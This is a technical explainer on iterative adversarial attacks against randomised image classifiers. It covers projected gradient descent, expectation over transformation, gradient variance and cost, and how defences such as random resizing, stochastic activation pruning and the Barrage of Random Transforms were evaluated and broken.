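# Iterative adversarial attacks on stochastic models: the cost and noise of estimated gradients

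## Iterative attacks on deterministic and stochastic models

An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, that someone has altered so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it but a person would notice little or no difference. An adversarial attack is a procedure for making such inputs. The standard attacks are iterative, changing the input in many small steps. Each step follows the gradient of the model's loss, which is the direction in which a small change to the pixels increases the model's error fastest. Researchers use these attacks mainly to evaluate defences. Those who propose a defence attack it and report how many images the model still classifies correctly.

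Many defences introduce new randomness at every prediction by adding noise to the image, rotating it by a random angle or switching off random parts of the network. A gradient from such a model is one sample out of many possible ones, so an iterative attack needs more computation, takes less reliable steps and may fail for reasons unrelated to the model's robustness. The same attack does not have these problems on a deterministic model.

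### The budget and the white-box attacker

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, set two conditions for an adversarial example x′ made from an image x. The distance between x and x′ must be small, and the model must assign x′ a class other than the true one. Researchers measure this distance with a norm and limit it to a perturbation budget ε. The most common norm in image work is ℓ∞, the largest change to any single pixel value. A common budget for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, is 8/255. This lets the attacker change all 3,072 colour values of a 32 × 32 image at once, each by up to 8 levels on the usual scale of 0 to 255. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong class, while a targeted attack has to produce one particular class.

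This is a convention, and nobody claims that real attackers follow it. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) calls the setting "highly limited" but defends it, arguing that a model that fails here will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its architecture, weights and defence, and how to compute gradients through all of it. Carlini and colleagues base this assumption on Kerckhoffs' principle in cryptography, which holds that a system should stay secure when everything except the key is public. In a randomised defence, the random values are somewhat like a key. The attacker knows their distribution but not the values the model will sample at prediction time. These values can legitimately be kept secret because the model draws new ones each time and queries do not reveal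 the next ones. A fixed vector added to every output would not qualify, since an attacker could recover it by subtraction. Jung and Szyller (2026) use the same threat model in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, where the attacker has full knowledge of the defence procedure, including for randomised defences.

### Projected gradient descent

The standard iterative attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it the form that most later work uses:

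xₜ₊₁ = Π[ xₜ + α · sign( ∇ₓ L(f(xₜ), y) ) ]

Here xₜ is the image after t steps, y is its true class and f(xₜ) is the model's output, a list of scores, one for each class. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from y. The gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels is ∇ₓ L. It gives, for each pixel value, how much the loss would rise if that value rose a little. The function "sign" keeps only the direction of each entry, +1 or −1, and α is the step size. Π is the projection, which returns the image to the permitted region whenever a step leaves it. The attack starts at the original image or at a random point within the budget.

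The attack uses the sign of the gradient because the ℓ∞ budget limits each pixel separately. If the loss is roughly linear over a short distance, the steepest permitted move shifts every pixel by the full α, up or down depending on the sign of its gradient entry. Projection under this norm only clips each value. For example, with an original colour value of 100, a budget of 8 levels and a step of 2, four steps in the same direction bring the value to 108. A fifth would bring it to 110, so the projection sets it back to 108. The older fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step of length ε, whereas PGD recomputes the gradient after every short step and can therefore follow a curved loss surface.

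### Why the deterministic case is easy

A deterministic model gives the same output and gradient each time it receives the same input. One forward pass computes the scores, one backward pass computes the gradient exactly (up to rounding), and one more prediction shows whether the attack has worked.

The attack can still require a lot of computation. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) point out in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* that running 1,000 PGD steps on every image in the ImageNet test set takes as many passes through the model as 100 epochs of training on the whole dataset. Most of that computation goes to images that are hard to attack. In their experiments, the median attack on an undefended ImageNet classifier needed three steps with a perturbation budget of 4/255.

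Deterministic models allow a set of dependable checks on an attack, and Doldo and colleagues found one that is provably correct. PGD with a fixed step size uses only the gradient at the current point, so if it returns to a point it has already visited, it will repeat the same moves forever. Stopping the attack there cut the number of steps by up to 96%, depending on the model, without changing the measured robustness.

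There is also good evidence that PGD finds most of what a gradient-based attack can find on such models. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of five images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack using gradients alone would do much better. Later results mostly support this. Doldo and colleagues report that on ImageNet, the robust accuracy measured with plain PGD is typically within 1% of that measured with an ensemble of attacks that needs much more computation.

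That ensemble belongs to *RobustBench* (2020), a public leaderboard for defended models. The leaderboard accepts only models with a "fully deterministic forward pass". Its organisers acknowledged that this restriction might bias the leaderboard and promised to lift it once there was a reliable standard test for the excluded kinds of model.

### Stochastic classifiers

Däubener and Fischer (2022), in *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks*, define a stochastic classifier as a function f(x, θ) of an input x and a random vector θ, which the model samples from a distribution p(θ). The output is a score for each class. With θ fixed, the function is an ordinary deterministic classifier, but the model samples a new θ each time it runs. A draw is one such sample together with its output and gradient.

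The definition says nothing about where θ enters, and in practice it enters in several places:

- **Input noise.** The model adds random noise to every pixel before classifying the image. Randomised smoothing, the best-known method of this type, classifies many noisy copies and takes a vote.
- **Random transformations.** The defence crops, rescales or rotates the image at random. A simple case that Gao, Shumailov and colleagues, in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (2022), examined turns each image by an angle between −90 and 90 degrees.
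- **Randomness inside the network.** Bayesian neural networks sample their weights from a distribution, and dropout switches off randomly chosen units.
- **Diffusion purification.** The defence adds noise to the image and then removes it with a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into realistic images, in the hope that the adversarial perturbation will disappear along with the noise. An ordinary classifier then labels the cleaned image.

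A model whose scores vary also needs a rule for choosing a class. The rule that needs the least computation takes one draw and reports the class with the highest score. Another averages the scores over n draws, (1/n) Σ f(x, θᵢ), and reports the class with the highest average. Majority voting finds the highest-scoring class in each of n draws and reports the most frequent one. These rules can disagree. Suppose there are two classes and three draws, and the correct class leads by 1 point in two draws but trails by 5 in the third. Majority voting picks the correct class, but averaging picks the wrong one.

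The required n depends on how much the model varies. The appendix to *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* reports that defences with little randomness use a single draw, random cropping uses 30, and the most heavily randomised defences use 500 or more. A vote count changes only in jumps, so it has no useful gradient. Gao and colleagues therefore use votes for the defended model's predictions but compute the attack's gradients from the scores that determine those votes.

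As n grows, the average converges to the expected score E[f(x, θ)]. Hill, Mitchell and Zhu (2020), in *Stochastic Security*, stress that this expected score is a deterministic function of x, even though it usually can't be computed exactly. They argue that this is the function to attack and defend, and that any finite number of draws only approximates it.

### What randomness changes for the attacker

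When PGD runs unchanged on a stochastic model, each step uses the gradient for whichever θ the model sampled. This gradient may be a poor estimate of the mean gradient over all θ. The sign step makes the problem worse for weak signals. Suppose the gradient entry for one pixel follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1. A single draw then has the right sign only 54% of the time, but PGD moves the pixel by the full α whether or not the sign is right. On a deterministic model, even an entry of 0.0001 gives the right sign every time.

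An attack on a stochastic model also succeeds only with some probability. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) write in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* that a deterministic model classifies a given input correctly in either 0% or 100% of trials, while a randomised one does so with some probability p in between. The model classifies the finished image using different random draws from those that guided the attack, so a perturbation that worked on the first set can fail on the second.

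The reverse error also happens. Hill and colleagues found many images whose predicted label changed between runs when they averaged about 10 draws but was consistently correct when they averaged about 150. An evaluator who checks such an image once may mistake an unlucky draw for a successful attack. Any reported success rate therefore depends on the number of draws used for each verdict and on whether the attacker may resubmit the same image until it succeeds.

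Attacking a stochastic model also takes more computation. The usual remedy for noisy gradients, expectation over transformation (EOT), averages the gradients of m random draws at each step. An attack of k steps therefore computes k × m gradients per image, while the same attack on a deterministic model computes k. With 100 steps and 30 draws, the total is 3,000 gradients per image.

Some checks that are reliable on deterministic models also stop working on stochastic ones. A return to an earlier point no longer proves that PGD is stuck, since the next gradient will come from a new θ. As a partial substitute, Carlini and colleagues suggest fixing the randomness at one value and attacking the resulting deterministic model. If that fails too, the problem is probably in the attack itself. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), a study aimed at breaking published defences,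 calls defences with random elements "notoriously difficult to evaluate".

### Why a weak attack flatters a defence

The true robust accuracy of a model is the share of test inputs that it classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. (Some papers, including that of Gao and colleagues, divide by the number of inputs that the model classified correctly before the attack, which gives a higher figure.) Checking every perturbation is intractable for most networks, so researchers run an attack and count the inputs that the model still classifies correctly. A successful attack proves that the model is not robust on that input, but a failed attack may have missed a perturbation that would have worked. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy, and a stronger attack can tighten that bound.

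With a stochastic model, the bound holds only if the evaluator judges success on enough random draws. Counting every unlucky draw as a successful attack can make the measured figure lower than the true one.

*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) explains that, because of this bias, a high score may reflect a strong defence or a weak attack, and the score alone does not distinguish them. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes that researchers build a deliberately vulnerable version of their defence and run their own attack on it. If the attack fails on that version, its failure on the original is poor evidence of robustness. Certified defences avoid the problem by proving, for a particular input, that no perturbation up to a certain size changes the prediction. One counterexample refutes such a certificate, but Jung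 and Szyller observe that no single adversarial example can refute a claim of, say, 60% robust accuracy, because the claim already allows for failures.

Gradient masking, also called obfuscated gradients, is the most common reason an attack is weak without its user noticing. The defence appears to work because its gradients are missing, misleading or too noisy to follow, but the adversarial examples still exist. Athalye and colleagues list symptoms of masking, including one-step attacks that beat iterative ones, random search that finds adversarial examples PGD missed, and larger budgets that bring no more successes. The causes they list include random gradients, operations that have no derivative, and computations so deep that the gradient vanishes or explodes.

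The answer to masking is an adaptive attack, designed to defeat a specific defence with full knowledge of how it works. Carlini and colleagues consider tests against non-adaptive attacks to be of "very limited utility".

Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) is a standard tool for adaptive attacks, which Athalye and colleagues introduced for components without a usable gradient. The attacker runs the real component on the forward pass and replaces it with a smooth substitute on the backward pass. If the component g only cleans up the image, so that g(x) ≈ x, the substitute can be the identity function. The attacker then computes the classifier's gradient at the cleaned image and applies it to the original.

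The defence that Hill and colleagues proposed shows how much the choice of attack can matter. It purifies CIFAR-10 images through 1,500 small random updates and then passes them to an ordinary classifier, which has no robustness of its own. The defended model classified 84% of images correctly without an attack, and 79% when the images had been perturbed by running PGD on the bare classifier. An adaptive attack, which combined BPDA with averaging over draws, reduced accuracy to 55% at the same budget of 8/255. Both attacks give only upper bounds on the model's robustness, so its true robustness may be lower than 55%. BPDA provided a usable gradient for each draw, but the gradients still differed between draws, so the attack also needed averaging.

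## 2017–2018: averaging gradients over random draws, and what it costs

Averaging gradients over random draws began as a way to fool classifiers in the physical world. By 2017 researchers could easily make an image that fooled a classifier on screen, but the effect often vanished when someone printed the image and photographed it from another angle or in other light. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) showed that real systems were less safe than this suggested. They treated the angle, distance and lighting as random variables and searched for one perturbation that would work for most of their values.

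### Objects that fool a classifier from most angles

Their method was the original form of EOT. The attacker picks a distribution T of transformations t, such as rotations, rescalings and added noise, and looks for an image x′ that maximises

E[ log P(y′ | t(x′)) ] − λ · E[ d(t(x′), t(x)) ]

where both expectations run over transformations from T. The first term is the average log-probability that the classifier gives to the attacker's target class y′. The second is a penalty for visible changes. The distance d compares the two images after the transformation, since that is what the camera records, and λ sets how heavily the penalty counts. Nobody can compute these expectations exactly, so at each step the attack samples some transformations, differentiates through them and through the classifier, and averages the results.

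The first test used 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, and gave each a random target class. On average, the classifier classified a perturbed photograph as its target class under 96.4% of random transformations.

For solid objects, the transformation is a rendering program that wraps a texture around a shape and draws it from a random viewpoint. With the viewpoint fixed, each rendered pixel is a weighted sum of texture pixels plus a constant, so the gradient is easy to compute. Across 200 textures for ten objects, the average success rate fell to 83.4%, with a long tail of textures that did much worse. Athalye and colleagues then 3D-printed a turtle and a baseball and took 100 photographs of each. The classifier labelled the turtle a rifle in 82 photographs and a turtle in only 2. It labelled the baseball an espresso in 59 and a baseball in 10.

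Wider ranges of transformation generally needed larger perturbations. For the solid objects, each step of the attack averaged gradients over 40 viewpoints. Rendering new viewpoints took a lot of computation, so the attack reused up to 32 of the 40 from the previous step.

### The gradient of an average

A randomised defence does deliberately what the camera does by accident, so here too a single perturbation has to work across the whole distribution of the random values θ. The natural quantity to maximise is the expected loss, J(x) = E[ L(f(x, θ), y) ]. Its gradient is

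∇J(x) = ∇ E[ L(f(x, θ), y) ] = E[ ∇ L(f(x, θ), y) ]

The second equality is the core of EOT. An expectation is a weighted sum, and the derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives. The attacker can therefore take m draws, compute an ordinary gradient for each and average them:

ĝ = (1/m) Σ ∇ L(f(x, θᵢ), y)

On average this estimate equals the true mean gradient, whatever m is. Even a single draw is unbiased, only noisy.

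Suppose one pixel's gradient is +3 in half of the draws and −1 in the other half. The mean is +1, so the attacker should brighten the pixel, even though this lowers the loss in half of the draws. An attacker who took a single draw and got −1 would darken it.

Swapping the derivative and the expectation requires a reasonably well-behaved loss, and rounding violates this requirement. If a defence adds uniform noise between −0.5 and 0.5 to a number and then rounds the result, the average output equals the original number, so its derivative is 1. But each draw has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so averaging the gradients gives zero however many draws the attacker takes. The attacker therefore needs to use BPDA's smooth substitute for the rounding before averaging.

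Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), who proposed a randomised defence in *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, had already written that an attacker's best single step under an ℓ∞ budget follows the sign of the expected gradient. They wrote that this expectation cannot be computed analytically, so they estimated it by sampling.

### Three randomised defences and what happened to them

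In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from the machine-learning conference ICLR 2018 and used expectation over transformation (EOT) on three of them.

The clearest case is random resizing and padding, from *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2017). The defence enlarges a 299 × 299 image to a random size of up to 330 pixels a side, then places it at a random position in a 331 × 331 frame of zeros, giving 12,528 possible patterns. Combined with an adversarially trained network, it came second among 107 teams in a 2017 defence competition.

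Xie and colleagues called an attack on every pattern at once "computationally impossible", so they attacked a fixed set of 21 patterns instead. Their most damaging attack on Inception-v3, a standard network, took one step with a budget of 10 levels and left 32.8% accuracy on images that the network had originally classified correctly. One of their iterative attacks cut accuracy to 0.6% on the 21 patterns, but the defended model still got 62.9% right on fresh random patterns. In a smaller experiment with four padding patterns, they attacked three and tested on the fourth, where another iterative attack left accuracy at 97.2%.

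Xie and colleagues read these gaps as evidence that randomisation works. *Obfuscated Gradients* argues, more convincingly, that the attack had overfitted to the fixed patterns. EOT avoids this by sampling new patterns at every step. An EOT attack with 1,000 steps and 30 draws per step reduced accuracy from 32.8% to 0.0%. It used a budget of 8 levels, smaller than the 10 that Xie and colleagues had allowed, and made the model predict a target class chosen in advance.

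Athalye and colleagues reported the same figure when they counted an attack as successful only if the model misclassified the image ten times out of ten. An image that fools the model on 90% of draws passes that test only about 35% of the time, so the figure is also not a product of unlucky draws.

The second defence came from *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (2017), which tested five ways of processing an image before classification. Three involved randomness:

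- **Cropping and rescaling** classifies 30 random crops and takes a vote.
- **Total variation minimisation** drops random pixels and fills the gaps with the smoothest image that fits the rest.
- **Image quilting** rebuilds the picture from small patches of clean images.

The strongest versions kept over 60% accuracy under the paper's own attacks, which the paper attributed to the attacker's inability to see the random values. EOT alone defeated the cropping. The other two also lack usable gradients, so Athalye and colleagues combined EOT with BPDA. Accuracy under the strongest defence fell to 0% at the smallest budget in the original paper.

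The third defence is stochastic activation pruning, or SAP. In each layer, SAP randomly keeps some activations, favouring large ones, and sets the rest to zero. It then scales up the activations it kept so that each activation's average value is unchanged. On CIFAR-10, Dhillon and colleagues reported 76.7% accuracy under an iterative attack with a budget of 4 levels. The attack averaged gradients over 10 random draws at each step but took only four steps.

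In the same experiment, Dhillon and colleagues also computed the attack on the ordinary, unpruned network and tried the resulting images on SAP. Accuracy dropped to 50.8%, so the attack worked better when it ignored the defence than when it differentiated through it. They explained that iterative attacks on SAP are "much more expensive to compute and noisier".

*Obfuscated Gradients* reported that an attack using 500 steps, with 10 draws per step, cut SAP's accuracy to 9% at about the same budget and to 0% at 8 levels. Under the ten-out-of-ten rule, accuracy at 8 levels was still below 10%. *Obfuscated Gradients* also states that the SAP paper tried only one-step attacks, which is not true of the version with the four-step experiment.

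Those figures turned out to have come from a weakened copy of the defence, as a designer of SAP and one of its attackers jointly reported in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* (Dhillon and Carlini, 2020). SAP averages its outputs over many forward passes, but Carlini's re-implementation left that step out. It therefore had to prune far less than the real defence to reach the published accuracy of about 83% on unattacked images.

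The EOT attack stopped working against a correct version with outputs averaged over 100 passes. Even after more than 10,000 steps, it reached the target class on fewer than half of the images. Images made on the unpruned network succeeded 70% of the time. This led Dhillon and Carlini to run the pruned network on the forward pass and differentiate as if the pruning were absent. This use of BPDA reduced accuracy to 0.1%.

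The substitute gradient broke SAP, rather than the average of 10 draws. This gradient is slightly wrong but much less noisy. The error is probably small because SAP's rescaling preserves each activation on average, so the unpruned network roughly approximates the mean. Accepting a small bias to reduce noise worked well against this defence, but Dhillon and Carlini warn against making this a general rule, since BPDA makes many attacks worse.

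In 2022, *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* repeated the other two attacks with one draw per step to test whether they needed the averaging.

### How far off is an average of m draws?

Call the mean gradient μ and a single-draw gradient gᵢ. The gradient variance V is the expected squared distance between them, E‖gᵢ − μ‖². Write vᵢ = gᵢ − μ for the error of one draw. The error of the average is then (1/m) Σ vᵢ, and its squared length contains two kinds of term. There are m terms of the form ‖vᵢ‖², each with expected value V. The rest are products of errors from different draws, which average to zero because the draws are independent. That leaves

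E‖ĝ − μ‖² = (1/m²) · m · V = V/m

This textbook result holds for fresh, independent draws at one fixed image. *DIGN* (Ye, Wang and Zhou, 2026) uses it to analyse how many samples an attack on a recent randomised defence needs.

The mean squared error is inversely proportional to the number of draws, m, so the typical error, its square root, is √(V/m). Halving the typical error takes four times as many draws, and cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many.

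The formula does not depend on the number of possible random patterns, which is why 12,528 padding patterns were no obstacle. If the gradients vary equally, 30 draws estimate the mean gradient about as well over 12,528 patterns as over 12 million, just as a pollster does not need a larger sample for a larger country. The relative squared error, V/(m‖μ‖²), depends on how V compares with the squared length of the mean gradient, so a defence can make the attacker's job harder either by increasing the variation or by shrinking the mean.

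An error of a given length could point anywhere, so it helps to convert it into an angle. In a space with thousands of dimensions, random errors spread over many directions are nearly perpendicular to any fixed direction, including μ. By Pythagoras, the estimate's squared length is then about ‖μ‖² + V/m, while its component along μ stays at about ‖μ‖. The cosine of the angle between them is the ratio of the two lengths:

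cos(ĝ, μ) ≈ 1 / √(1 + V/(m‖μ‖²))

A cosine of 1 means the estimate points in the true direction, and 0 means it is perpendicular to it. If V is 100 times ‖μ‖², one draw gives a cosine of about 0.10 (84 degrees), twenty draws give 0.41, a hundred give 0.71 (45 degrees), and a thousand give 0.95. The approximation is less accurate if the noise is concentrated in a few directions.

An attacker can estimate the ratio V/‖μ‖² before choosing m. Ye and colleagues note that the expected dot product of two independent single-draw gradients is ‖μ‖². If the gradients have similar lengths, their average cosine is therefore about 1/(1 + V/‖μ‖²). An average cosine of 0.5 means the ratio is about 1, so a few draws per step are enough, while an average of 0.01 means the ratio is about 100.

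Experiments in a slightly different setting support the general pattern. In *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2018) attacked ordinary deterministic networks, but added random noise to copies of the image and averaged the gradients, aiming for perturbations that would also fool other networks. As they increased the number of noisy copies, the averaged gradient aligned steadily better with the gradient of the other network they were trying to fool.

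### From noisy directions to noisy steps

PGD under an ℓ∞ budget keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, so averaging helps a pixel only by making its sign right more often. In the earlier example, a pixel's gradient has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1. The average of m draws has the same mean but a standard deviation of 1/√m. If the average is roughly normal, its sign is right with probability Φ(0.1√m), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. An image made entirely of such pixels would have V/‖μ‖² = 100, the same ratio as in the cosine example.

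With one draw per step, the pixel moves the right way 54% of the time and the wrong way 46%, so its average progress is 0.08 of a step length per step. The random spread in its position grows with the square root of the number of steps. After 10 steps, the expected progress is 0.8 of a step length and the spread is about 3. The expected progress doesn't match the spread until about step 157.

The budget adds a second problem. Suppose the pixel may move up to 8 levels either way in steps of 2. When it reaches the limit in the correct direction, the next wrong sign pulls it back. It keeps moving throughout a long attack, and the table shows its average position. The calculation assumes, for simplicity, that the pixel's gradient distribution stays the same as the image changes.

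| Draws per step (m) | Cosine with the mean gradient | Sign correct | Average long-run shift in the right direction (limit: 8 levels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 54% | 2.1 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 62% | 5.2 |
| 20 | 0.41 | 67% | 6.1 |
| 100 | 0.71 | 84% | 7.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.95 | 99.9% | 8.0 |

With a single draw, the pixel uses about a quarter of its budget, and running the attack longer does not help. An evaluator who sees the loss level off might conclude that the attack has converged, which is true in a sense, but the result is poor. Either more draws or smaller steps would improve it. With steps of a quarter of a level, the single-draw pixel would settle at about 6.5 levels, but it would need several hundred steps to get there.

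Smaller steps do not always work, because the most common sign of the gradient can differ from the sign of its mean. If a pixel's gradient is −1 in 90% of draws and +11 in the other 10%, the mean is +0.2, so the pixel should go up. Sign steps based on a single draw move it down 90% of the time, whatever their size. Averaging 10 draws before taking the sign gives the correct direction about 65% of the time.

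### What convergence theory promises

Optimisation theory has a general statement about how noise slows an iterative method. Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, apply it to attacks. If the objective is smooth and convex, if the gradient estimates have variance of at most σ², and if the step size suits the problem, then the error after T steps is of order

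1/T + σ/√T

The error is the gap between the value reached and the best possible value, and T is the number of attack steps, k. On a deterministic model, σ is zero and only the first term remains, so taking ten times as many steps cuts the bound to a tenth. When the noise term dominates, the same improvement takes a hundred times as many steps.

Averaging m draws divides σ by √m. If σ₁² is the variance bound for a single draw, the second term becomes σ₁/√(k × m), which depends only on the total number of gradients. That term is the same for 100 steps of 30 draws as for 3,000 steps of one draw, since both use 3,000 gradients. The first term is smaller with more steps. The theory therefore gives no reason to think that large averages are always the best use of a fixed number of gradients.

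It also doesn't apply very directly. An attacker is climbing the loss, so the condition that matters is concavity, which rules out lesser peaks where the attack could get stuck. A neural network's loss is not guaranteed to be concave in its input. For functions without that guarantee, *Stochastic First- and Zeroth-order Methods for Nonconvex Stochastic Programming* (2013) proves a weaker result, that the method finds an approximate stationary point, where the gradient is close to zero. That point could be the highest peak, a lesser one or a flat stretch with nothing adversarial nearby.

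This may matter less in practice, because Mądry and colleagues found that PGD reached similar losses from many starting points on deterministic networks. But this was an observation about those networks, and it may not hold for a defence built to make the gradients unhelpful.

The perturbation budget is a smaller difficulty. Ghadimi, Lan and Zhang (2013), in *Mini-batch Stochastic Approximation Methods for Nonconvex Stochastic Composite Optimization*, analysed a method that averages several sampled gradients at each step and stays within a permitted region, much as PGD with EOT does. They chose the number of samples per step based on the total number the user can draw. But their method uses the gradient itself, while standard ℓ∞ attacks use its sign, which can be badly biased even when the gradient estimate is unbiased, as in the lopsided pixel example.

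Sitawarin and colleagues still found the bound useful for deciding what to measure. In their experiments on a defence that combines many random image transformations, attacks with lower gradient variance were more effective, and they then designed loss functions to reduce that variance. They also measured the cosine similarity between each draw's gradient and the mean gradient, and the share of signs that matched. Both correlated closely with the variance.

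### Counting the cost

*On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* proposes measuring an attack's strength by k × m, the total number of gradients per image, because the number of steps alone is a poor measure when the model is stochastic. By this measure, one step with 100 draws equals 100 steps with one draw each. The attack on random resizing used 30,000 gradients per image, and the one on SAP used 5,000.

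Attacking all 12,528 patterns at each of 1,000 steps would have taken about 12.5 million gradients per image, so Xie and colleagues had some reason to rule it out. Sampling reduced the number of gradients by a factor of roughly 400.

Two attacks that compute the same number of gradients can take different amounts of time. The k steps must run one after another because each starts from the image produced by the previous step. The m draws within a step are independent, so a graphics processor (GPU) can compute them in parallel if it has enough capacity. It usually does for a single image with 30 draws, and the step then takes little longer than one with a single draw.

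Limited memory removes most of this advantage when the attacker has many images. The backward pass needs the intermediate values from the forward pass, so each draw in progress needs its own memory. Suppose a GPU can hold 256 images at once. Attacking the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 for 100 steps then takes about 4,000 batches on a deterministic model. Those batches already fill the memory, so using 30 draws per step raises the total to about 120,000. The evaluator can avoid running out of memory by processing the draws in turn and adding up the gradients, but this saves no time.

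These costs were a real constraint in 2018. Dhillon and colleagues reported that one backward pass through SAP took about 20 seconds for 512 images on eight GPUs. A single attack step took about 0.6 hours with 100 draws and 6 hours with 1,000. At that speed, 500 steps of 10 draws would take about 28 hours per batch of 512 images. (The attackers' own implementation used a faster way of choosing which neurons to drop.)

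The transformation itself can take up some of the computing time, as rendering the turtle did. Reusing old viewpoints saves rendering time, but the errors in successive steps are then no longer independent, because the same unrepresentative viewpoints push the image in the same direction several times in a row. An attack that never draws new viewpoints is using a fixed set, like the 21 patterns to which Xie and colleagues' attack overfitted.

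How to divide a fixed number of gradients between more steps and more draws per step was an open question in 2018. Wu and colleagues gave an early comparison at 100 gradients per image. Five steps, each averaging gradients over 20 noisy copies of the image, fooled a different network far more often than 100 ordinary steps did, for example 80.6% of the time against 50.1% for one pair of networks. This is weak evidence about stochastic models because the 100-step attack used exact gradients with no noise, so the experiment did not compare two ways of allocating random draws. It shows that smoothing helps a perturbation carry over to another network.

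Athalye and colleagues argue in *Obfuscated Gradients* that this extra computation should not count in a defence's favour, since a defence is not more robust just because it takes ten times as long to attack. They call it "not meaningful" to limit an attacker to less than several thousand steps. This seems right as a definition of robustness, but evaluators also have limited computing time and may stop early. Sitawarin and colleagues report that about 10 steps of PGD bring accuracy close to its final value on deterministic models, whereas even their improved attack on random transformations needed more than 1,000 steps before accuracy levelled off. An evaluator who used only 10 steps on random transformations would have made the defence look much stronger than it was.

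### Step sizes, stopping and choosing the best image

Modern attacks include rules that save computation by tracking the loss. On a stochastic model, the tracked loss is only a sample.

One such rule shortens the step when the loss stops rising. Suppose a step raises the expected loss by 0.1, but each measurement of the loss has a standard deviation of 1. The measured loss then rises only 53% of the time, so almost half of the good steps look like failures. Averaging the loss over 20 draws improves this to 62%. The rule can therefore shrink the step size long before the attack has made much progress, leaving later steps too small to change the image much.

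Early stopping causes a separate problem when the model is stochastic. Against a deterministic model, an attack can stop at the first misclassification, because the model will misclassify that image every time. But suppose a stochastic model misclassifies a perturbed image on 10% of draws. If the attack checks for success once after each of 20 steps, and the error rate stays at 10%, it has an 88% chance of seeing at least one error and stopping with an image that the model will classify correctly 90% of the time.

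Sitawarin and colleagues give this as one reason why AutoAttack, a standard set of automated attacks designed for deterministic models, performed poorly. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, their randomised defence classified 89.0% of images correctly without an attack. Plain PGD with EOT reduced this to 70.8%. AutoAttack with 10 draws per gradient reduced it only to 85.5%, and AutoAttack's separate mode for random models reduced it only to 88.6%.

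Many attacks also keep the highest-loss image found along the way. When the measurements are noisy, that image tends to be one that had a lucky draw. If 100 images along the attack's path all have the same expected loss, the highest reading will be about 2.5 standard deviations above it by chance alone. If the images differ, a lucky reading can cause the attack to keep a mediocre image over a better one. Ye and colleagues select by a loss averaged over m draws, which shrinks this error by a factor of √m but does not remove it. They then measure accuracy on 16 fresh draws, so a lucky reading during the search is not counted as a successful attack. It can still cause the attack to select the wrong image, which makes the defence look stronger than it is. Scoring the best few candidates again on new draws before choosing one would reduce that risk and needs only forward passes.

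## 2019–2022: the Barrage of Random Transforms and attacks with less noisy gradients

By the end of 2018, attackers had used EOT and BPDA to defeat random resizing, cropping, quilting and activation pruning. Raff, Sylvester and colleagues (2019) proposed the next prominent randomised defence in *Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense*. They accepted that any one such trick would fail, and tested whether a large number of weak defences, combined at random, would be strong.

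### Up to ten random transforms in a row

The Barrage of Random Transforms, or BaRT, uses 25 image transforms in ten groups. These include compressing the image as a JPEG, rounding its colours to fewer levels, swirling it around a random point, adding noise, and cropping it and stretching what is left. For each prediction, the model picks k transforms, gives each one random settings and applies them in random order before classifying the result. The model also trains on transformed images so that it can classify them despite the distortion.

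*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, points out that the number of transform sequences grows exponentially with their length. Ten transforms can be ordered in 3.6 million ways, before counting their settings. But as with the padding patterns, the number of sequences does not matter to an attacker who samples them. BaRT can make the attack harder only by making the gradients vary more relative to their mean.

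On ImageNet, an undefended ResNet-50 (a standard network) classified 76% of images correctly without an attack and none under attack. NVIDIA's project summary, *Combating Adversarial Attacks with a Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT)*, reports 65% and 36% with ten transforms. With five transforms, accuracy under attack was only 16%. Raff and colleagues described the 36% as a 24-fold improvement over a network trained on attacked images (adversarial training), which had 1.5% accuracy under attack. Targeted attacks on the ten-transform version never succeeded.

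The evaluation was serious by the standards of the time. The team confirmed that it could defeat every transform individually, then attacked the combinations with PGD, BPDA and EOT, using up to 40 draws per step. NVIDIA put the total at almost a year of computing on one of its multi-GPU servers. The turtle attack of 2017 had also averaged over 40 viewpoints per step, and the attack on random resizing had used 30 draws per step for 1,000 steps, so NVIDIA was wrong to call 40 draws "unheard of".

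### What nearly perpendicular steps mean

To explain why BaRT worked, Raff and colleagues measured the absolute cosine similarity between the gradients at successive PGD steps. They ran 40 steps on 1,000 images, with 40 draws per step. The similarity averaged 0.28 on the undefended network but 0.016 with ten transforms, so successive gradients were almost perpendicular. They had found no vanishing or exploding gradients. They concluded that PGD had turned into a kind of random search because no single perturbation could work against so many combinations of transforms.

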